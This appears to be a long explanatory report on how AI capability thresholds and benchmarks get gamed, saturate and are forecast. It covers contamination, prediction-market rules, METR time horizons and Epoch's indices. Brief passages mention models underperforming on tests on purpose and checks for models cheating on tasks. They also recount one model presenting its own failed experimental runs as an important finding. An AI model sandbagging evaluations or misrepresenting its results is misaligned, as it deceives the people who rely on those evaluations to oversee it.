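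Developers commonly filter exact copies of test questions out of their training data, but near copies, which pose the same problem in different words, get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for near copies in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all of the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger body of text used earlier. They found near copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a harder set from the contest site CodeForces. The best single filter they tried removed 6.5% of the near copies.

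They then measured how much training on near copies raises scores. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the one with no near copies in the training data. In a more realistic test, the 10,000 training examples included four near copies of each question in one half. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data.

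A weakness of the realistic test is that its rate of four in 10,000 comes from MBPP, whose exercises are so common that near copies are widespread. The researchers found no natural near copies of MuSR in the data they searched. Near copies also barely helped on a set of logic puzzles. But those of MBPP problems raised the score on a different programming benchmark by about 12 points, which suggests that the model had learned something useful. The models were far smaller than frontier ones, but Spiesberger and colleagues expect near copies to be at least as common in frontier training data, because companies building frontier models use more data and often rephrase it to make more.

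A developer can raise a score without changing the model by choosing a favourable harness or spending far more on computing, as the ARC-AGI results showed.

### Developers who want to avoid a breach

A company that has promised expensive safeguards once a model reaches a threshold has a reason not to find out that the model has reached it. The easiest course is to skip the test, or to run it and keep the result private. Either way, outsiders see no result, so a carelessly worded null prediction appears to hold.

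Testing a weaker version is harder to spot because it produces a real score. The developer might test an early copy of the model or limit it to brief reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 varied so widely with reasoning effort that a developer could have put it on either side of a 50% threshold by choosing the setting, without saying anything false. The two calculations above also apply in reverse. A developer can allow one attempt and report a 5% success rate where an attacker with twenty attempts would succeed 64% of the time. It can also report the lowest score from ten equal variants, which will be about 2.8 points too low.

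A model may also underperform on a test, so a low score is not proof that an ability is absent.

Finally, the company can rewrite the threshold. Suppose it has promised to act when a model can "carry out a cyberattack on a company network", and an internal test suggests that its next model can. Before publishing anything, it changes the text to "reliably carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended company network, without human help". The change is suspicious because the company made it after seeing a result, even though each addition may be sensible given how loosely the original was worded. Outsiders might not know about the result.

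Critics can investigate the high score that a forced breach produces, but an avoided breach may leave nothing to investigate. The lack of well-documented avoided breaches is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

### Forecasters and traders

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens, so the share price gives a rough probability of that event. But the market pays out according to its rules, which may differ from what its title suggests.

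In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which was just enough for a gold medal, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The prediction market Polymarket had a question on whether "any AI" would get a gold medal there by the end of the year. A copy on Polymarket Explorer shows that 929 traders had exchanged about $1 million, and the last trades it lists priced "No" at 99.9 cents.

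The reason is probably a later part of the rules, which named the organisers of two separate AI contests as the sources for the ruling. The answer would be "Yes" if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Someone who bought "Yes" after reading the news was right about AI but had misunderstood the question. In that market, the null prediction "no AI will win gold in 2025" looked almost certain to hold, even though two AI systems had reached the standard for gold.

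Traders on the site Manifold faced the same problem with differently worded questions. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "No" on 29 July. Its rules required evidence that somebody unaffiliated with the developer had been able to run the model and produce the solutions, and the experimental models were not public.

Commenters on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* began arguing about how the question should be resolved before the contest took place. The question tracked a wager between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written about whether the "technical capability" existed at the end of 2025, which might cover a model that nobody had entered at the time. One trader thought it fair to test a new model on the most recent Olympiad afterwards, provided it had not seen the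 questions, but said the decision was up to Christiano and Yudkowsky.

Polymarket's question for 2026 named the same two sources, so the gap in the wording remained. At one point, traders priced "Yes" at 82 cents.

Naming a precise source and time prevents some disputes but creates new ways to game the threshold. On the exchange Kalshi, traders can bet on which company's model will lead the coding table of the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. US Eastern time on 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the rules ignore any later revision. A company whose model led at that moment because of a scoring error would still win.

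Kalshi also lists only nine companies. If any other company leads, all nine contracts pay nothing. In August the American company Abacus.AI, which had no contract, ranked fifth with a model it had adapted from one made by the Chinese company Moonshot. A panel of eight experts gave unlisted companies a 9.5% chance of winning.

Leaderboard selection can also affect payouts directly. Polymarket Explorer shows that the ruling in a market on whether Google would have the best AI model at the end of January 2026 depended on the highest Chatbot Arena score when somebody checked, with ties settled alphabetically. Arena argues that new votes remove the effect of luck, but this doesn't help traders if the check comes before those votes.

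Ambiguous rules are more dangerous when the judges have a stake in the outcome. Polymarket passes contested rulings to UMA, a separate system whose token holders vote on the answer. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that some of these voters held positions in the markets they ruled on. According to The Defiant, the same investigation found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume of disputed events on Polymarket at about $972 million. That total covers every subject, including politics and sport, so it does not show how often rulings on AI go wrong.

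Insider trading is a different problem, because traders with inside information can make the price more accurate while taking money from those who lack it. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report, which says that OpenAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor the trades. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets since March 2023, many of them on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5. It relied on signs such as account age and bet size, so some of the positions may have been innocent.

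*FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reported that US authorities had charged a Google employee with insider trading over bets on Polymarket. The bets allegedly relied on the company's search data and did not concern AI capabilities, but an employee who has seen a model's test scores could make the same kind of trade on a capability question. An employee who can also decide when to publish those scores could change the outcome, since many questions depend on what is public by a certain date.

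### Defences and their limits

| Abuse | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test or near copies | Hidden questions, and a second benchmark of the same skill | Near copies can raise scores on hidden questions too |
| Reporting the best variant or attempt | A cap on entries, publication of every score, and a rerun | Developers may select in private before they enter |
| Choosing the harness or overspending | A harness and budget fixed in advance | Limits can exclude a real ability |
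| Not running or publishing a test | An outside tester and a duty to publish | The company may control what the tester sees |
| Testing a weaker version | The tester chooses the version and settings | Outsiders may not know which models exist |
| Rewriting the threshold | Frozen public text | People can still reinterpret the words |
| Exploiting loose criteria | Examples of what does not count, and a judge with no stake | Authors cannot foresee every case |
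| Trading on inside information | Employers' bans and blocked accounts | Wallets can hide a trader's identity |

Researchers have tested hidden questions more directly than most of these defences, with discouraging results. In the MuSR experiment, scores rose 10 to 11 points on questions held out of training. Keeping half a benchmark secret therefore gives limited protection if the other half, or something like it, is in circulation. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another model's answers.

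Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark of the same skill. If only the target score rises, the developer has probably trained the model on something too close to the test. A suitable second benchmark is hard to find. In their own experiment, the one they paired with MuSR was so difficult that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing, so they could learn little from a flat score. They also suggest replacing questions continually, and LiveBench already rewrites its questions from time to time. This makes memorised answers less useful, but a rewritten question may still be a near copy of an old one.

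A rerun works well against lucky selection. In the earlier example, at least one of ten equal variants had about a 40% chance of reaching 83%. If the developer must choose one variant and it must reach 83% again on 500 fresh questions, the chance of passing both times falls to about 2%. A rerun doesn't help against training on near copies, because the advantage from those remains in the second test.

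Arena planned a similar remedy for its leaderboard. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A null prediction could exclude provisional scores. Singh and colleagues proposed stronger rules, including a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score, but did not test them. If the questions are public, a limit also wouldn't stop a developer from running the whole benchmark privately as often as it likes.

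The best evidence on frozen text and a duty to publish comes from preregistration in science. Its mixed record suggests that such rules work better when somebody enforces them.

A duty to publish needs a rule for missing results, because a missing result can be evidence. Suppose a company skips a promised test 30% of the time for innocent reasons. When it does run the test, it publishes every low score but hides 80% of the high ones. If the test is accurate, the chance that no result appears is 86% when the model has the ability and 30% when it doesn't. An observer who started at even odds should therefore respond to a missing result by putting the chance that the model has the ability at 74%. An author could declare that a missing result will be treated as a breach when deciding whether to add safeguards. The company would then lose by staying silent. It might still publish a result and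 withhold the details, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

The usual defence against loose criteria is to list near misses that do not count. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by* shows the rules for a market on when Anthropic would release its Claude Mythos model, which exclude a closed beta and placeholder text on the company's website. Such lists are based on earlier disputes, so they are weakest for events that nobody has tried to define before. Wen and colleagues tested whether language models with web access could match the quality of UMA's decisions. A model has no tokens at stake, but it may learn to repeat the voters' mistakes if it is judged by how often it agrees with them.

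Rules against insider trading have caught some people. Kalshi fined a user who traded on information from working for the YouTube star MrBeast, and in March it began blocking politicians, athletes and other relevant people in advance from certain politics and sports markets, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI already banned trading on its secrets, which gave it grounds to dismiss the employee but did not prevent the bets. A null prediction with no money attached avoids insider trading, although its author may still care about being right.

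Some rules that stop a company from forcing a breach also make it easier to avoid one. A cap of one attempt stops a company from advertising a lucky success, but also lets a company with a dangerous model report the 5% figure instead of the 64%. If the threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, the tester should allow as many attempts as a determined attacker could make and count the best variant, even though this will produce some false alarms.

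## What happens when a benchmark saturates, and what can replace it?

A threshold can stop working even if nobody games it. Suppose the menu for the robot dinner has a misprint that will ruin the dessert for any cook who follows it. The null prediction then cannot fail, however well robots cook. Benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, and some usually contain similar errors. These errors hardly matter while scores are low, but they matter a great deal once the benchmark nears saturation, when the top scores are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates models.

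### The real ceiling

If the answer key to a 1,000-question exam marks the correct answer wrong on 70 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 930. The prediction "no model will exceed 95%" could then fail only if a model gave the key's wrong answer on at least 21 of those 70 questions. A model might do that if it had seen the key, so a score above 95% would suggest a leak more than ability.

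MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from astronomy to law, was for years the most quoted test of language models. Timothy B. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which puts the highest score a model could earn through correct answers near 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, about three points below that maximum. Companies then stopped reporting the figure. A sceptic who had predicted in 2023 that no model would exceed 95% would probably still look right, but because of errors in the test rather than limits in the models.

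A one-point gain also means something different near the top of the scale. Statisticians often measure ability by the log-odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Moving from 50% to 51% raises this by 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70, about 18 times as much. Treating the second move as a larger gain in ability assumes that the remaining questions test the same ability as the rest. If they are faulty or merely obscure, a model can gain those points without becoming more capable.

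Chance also matters more near the top of a benchmark, because the gaps between models shrink. On a 500-question benchmark, the measured score of a model with a true score of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Two models that differ by two points could easily swap ranks in a rerun. An author who wants a threshold above 90% should first have experts check a sample of the questions.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

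The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault or a missing feature, and the code from before programmers addressed it. Hidden tests then check that the model's change works and has not broken anything else.

Some of these tests required details that the description never mentioned. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 problems, with three of them checking each one, and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon treated it as a standard measure of coding ability.

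OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress then slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the questions explained the slowdown, the company had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82.

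| Flaw | Problems (approximate) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 49 | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description does not give |
| Tests check for things nobody asked for | 26 | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

If the other 418 problems are sound, the real ceiling is 418 ÷ 500, or 83.6%, and the leading model had fewer than three points left to gain rather than the apparent 19. A model could still exceed this ceiling, because OpenAI described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might guess the right function name. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, which would have put the ceiling higher, between 90% and 95%.

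OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

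On 23 February 2026, OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer showed meaningful improvement in software development. It stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, in which it had found less contamination. OpenAI's own models are scored on these tests, so it is not a neutral judge. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks results from many companies, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

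Even before that, "85% on SWE-bench Verified" was not a single threshold. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February, scores rose significantly. A prediction that no model would reach 85% could have failed because of better test software, or because a model remembered the answers.

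A null prediction needs a clause stating what happens if its benchmark stops being useful. The simplest option is to declare the prediction void. The clause could instead move the threshold to a successor benchmark, but 85% on SWE-bench Pro is not the same achievement as 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same problem, since scores on each version have been no guide to scores on the next. Researchers have therefore looked for units that remain usable when a benchmark is replaced.

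### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work instead of a percentage. Forecasters rely on it heavily. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

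1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs each model six times on every task and checks suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
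5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve has this form, where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

In an invented example, a model has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours and k is 1. It would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 2 hours. A null prediction that includes "a time horizon of 8 hours" without a success rate could mean that a model succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks or on 80% of them.

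An 8-hour time horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about 50% of the time on tasks that take people 8 hours, though models usually finish much faster than people do. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person a day, because METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, much like a new employee, and take longer than somebody who knows the project. The 50% is also an average over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

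METR's time horizon estimates change when it changes the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also changed its testing software, which had a much smaller effect than the new tasks. The table shows the estimated 50% time horizons of six models under the old and new versions.

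| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Suppose somebody had predicted that no model released before September 2025 would have a three-hour time horizon. METR initially estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 18 minutes, so the prediction held. Five months later, using new tasks, METR raised that estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the prediction failed. METR considered the new tasks better but accepted that they slightly changed what it was measuring. Most of the new estimates also lay within the old margins of error. Neither point settles which estimate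 counts if the prediction specified only "as measured by METR".

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores crowd together near the ceiling. METR's time-horizon estimates instead become very uncertain, because METR can't tell where a model that solves nearly every task would start to fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

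Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up a month for it.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also gave models work that calls for judgment, and the results were weaker. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar may be low.

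A threshold declared on the old tasks doesn't mean quite the same thing on the new ones. For example, someone might have predicted in January 2026 that no public model would have a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. If they specified version 1.1, nobody can judge the prediction, because those tasks can't measure a horizon that long. If they accepted whatever METR publishes, the prediction failed in November, but on tasks that nobody outside METR could have examined in January. It would be fairer to carry the threshold over only if METR had tested several models on both sets of tasks and the two estimates for each model roughly agreed.

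A prediction about the doubling time of time horizons looks safer than one about a particular number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) analysed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3, turning 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. A prediction about the doubling time is still not safe from a change of tasks, because the move to version 1.1 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

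Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A sceptic who saw models get from 3 minutes to 30 quickly, and assumed they would get from there to 5 hours just as fast, would have set the threshold too high.

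### Epoch's combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, links old tests to new ones through models that have taken both. It relies on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula that the group used to build a similar index for mathematics:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

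Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together.

In this simplified example, the scores are invented, each test counts as a single question with *a* = 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
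| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| C | Not taken | 60% | 4.0 |

Model B's 90% on the old test implies an ability of 2.2. B scored only 20% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be about 3.6. C's 60% on the new test then implies an ability of 4.0, and the formula predicts that C would have scored 98% on the old test. On the old test, B gained 40 points over A, and C would have gained only 8 over B. On the common scale, the two gains are 2.2 and 1.8, which are nearly the same size.

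Analysts can also correct scores for known floors and ceilings. Epoch AI did this for an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It subtracted the score expected from guessing, then divided by the range between that score and the maximum possible score. The same correction raises GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU to about 95%, using 25% for guessing and a ceiling of 93.5%. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the ceiling, and the early estimate for SWE-bench Verified was far too high.

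A null prediction such as "no model will exceed 175 on the ECI before 2028" could still be tested after every benchmark now in the index saturates. But Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and nobody can tell from the number alone what a model at 175 could do. Epoch also estimates model abilities and benchmark difficulties together, so adding new results can shift old scores, and an author would have to save a copy of the data and the method along with the threshold.

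A single number can also hide large differences between subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, treats the subjects separately.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra would have breached a threshold of 165 only on the overall index, and Claude Fable 5.1 only on the software index.

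The choice of index can also affect whether progress seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizons and its mathematics index. Models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI found no acceleration in the WeirdML V2 index, whose problems allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in training, but the index also had fewer early results to compare. Epoch AI warned that the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

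*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes this objection much further. Naam compared 80% time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their models' performance on real work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is right, a threshold of one working day on the benchmark would correspond to about a quarter of an hour of real work.

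The gap is probably real, because METR says its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work. Its exact size is doubtful, partly because Naam tested an extrapolation from one measure to another, not METR's own measurements of those models. Some real requests may also be impossible, as Naam acknowledges, and these would lower the highest achievable success rate, as flawed questions do on a benchmark. If nobody can do a quarter of a company's tasks, perhaps because the data are missing, no model can succeed 80% of the time, however short the tasks are.

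### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Writing harder exam questions only postpones saturation. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known but unpublished answers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4. The newsletter Latent Space put the figure at 97.6% and called the benchmark completely saturated.

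An unsolved problem is a very different kind of threshold because it has no answer key for a model to memorise, and a proof is either complete or not. Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify every step, which settles most disputes about whether the proof is right. People still have to check that the statement given to the software matches the original problem, because a small translation error can make the problem much easier.

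Researchers who test AI on unsolved problems have to check that the problems are really unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the announcement.

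The searches were useful because they found papers that a specialist had missed. But a null prediction that "no AI will solve a problem listed as open" might have appeared to fail even though the AI had produced no new mathematics. A better wording would count only solutions to problems that nobody had already published a solution to, and would give experts a few months to search for earlier work. That search is difficult because an old paper may contain the answer under a different name or as a step towards another result.

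Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The questions were chosen so that a computer program can check a proposed solution, which avoids months of expert review. This requirement favours problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding an object with stated properties. Much of mathematics consists of building theories and finding good questions, which no program can score.

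It is also hard to tell when an unsolved problem is close to being solved. A benchmark score may pass through 30%, 50% and 70% before it reaches a threshold of 90%, but a problem usually has no intermediate scores. No one knows beforehand how hard the problem is, either. It may have stayed open because it needs a revolutionary idea, or because few people tried. An author can reduce the effect of luck by declaring a list of thirty problems in advance and predicting how many AI will solve. Choosing one famous problem after AI has solved it would repeat the selection error of the twenty thresholds.

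The Millennium Prize problems are an example of how much the timing can surprise experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. The median answer was 60%. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

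The panel had judged the event more likely than not, and it happened, but the date was a surprise. If the experts thought the event had the same chance of happening each year until 2040, given that it had not happened yet, then 60% over fifteen years implies a chance of about 6% in the first year. Many of them probably expected AI to improve with time, which would make the first-year chance even smaller. A different forecaster, however, had given a 60% chance for 2025 alone, which was too early.

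The wording matters here as well. "Substantially help" is a weak condition that a mathematician could meet by using AI for a few important steps. Requiring the $1 million prize would be very strict, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept a proof before awarding it. The null prediction "no AI-assisted proof will win a Millennium Prize before 2028" will therefore almost certainly hold, even though the Riemann hypothesis was settled more than a year before that date.

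The proof is also weak evidence of what AI can do elsewhere. A model proving a theorem can try thousands of ideas and discard every one the proof checker rejects, but somebody deciding which research project to fund has no such checker.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure that other kind of ability by giving models its employees' work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, had earlier tried to automate parts of his job. The AI failed every task, though he forecast that it would succeed by the end of the decade. The group then assembled a larger set of tasks that includes designing graphics, planning research and running pilot experiments. Staff grade the results by hand against the standards they apply to each other's work.

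*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. This did not amount to doing 65% of the job, because someone still has to find and correct the faults in work that meets two-thirds of the standards. The models may also have met the easy standards and missed the hard ones.

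Some of the errors would have been serious in published research. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple, readable one. Both models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

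The November round tested six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's own index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they often preferred their own output to better work by people.

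Such tests are hard to saturate by training on an answer key, because there isn't one. They are still flawed thresholds, because Epoch's staff set and grade the tasks and may recognise a machine's style. One small organisation's work is also a narrow sample, and grading it by hand is slow.

Epoch also removes tasks that AI has learned to do. Before publishing the October results, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test of what AI still cannot do, but it means that "no model met our standard on any task" partly reflects which tasks remain. An author who wants to turn these tests into a null prediction should fix the task list on the day of the declaration and keep counting tasks that models later master. If that list had included the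 chart task, the prediction that no model would meet the standard on any task would already have failed.

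## How well have forecasters predicted when thresholds would fall?

A null prediction can only hold or fail, but many forecasters give probabilities instead. Someone who gave a threshold a 40% chance of falling was less wrong about its fall than someone who gave it 10%, and the Brier score measures the difference:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a robot will cook the three-course dinner by the deadline, and another gives 40%. They score 0.81 and 0.36 respectively if a robot cooks it, and 0.01 and 0.16 if none does. Forecasters are usually compared on their average score over many questions, and anyone who says 50% every time averages 0.25.

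Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A sceptic who gives the dinner a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.20 by saying "never".

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* graded the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the AI results that later occurred.

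| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups did badly, though the experts did less badly on every row. On the Olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84, and the other group's forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the Olympiad result alone multiplies the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI by 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). All four results together would multiply the odds by about 65 if the results were independent. The true figure is probably far lower, because all four were affected by the same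 surprise, which was that language models improved much faster than expected after 2022.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

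Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat either a "no change" rule, which assumes that things will stay as they are, or a rule that extends the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

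The institute's explanation is that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. An invented example shows how a rule can score well on such a list while predicting AI thresholds badly. Of 20 questions, 18 are about rare events that do not happen and two are about AI thresholds that fall. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero, so it scores 0 on 18 questions and 1 on the other two, an average of 0.10. A forecaster who says 30% every time averages 0.13, which is worse. On the two AI questions, though, the forecaster scores 0.49 and the rule scores 1, the worst possible.

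A null prediction stated with certainty applies the no-change rule to a single threshold. Someone who makes such predictions on subjects from nuclear war to carbon capture can build up a good record that is little help in predicting next year's AI.

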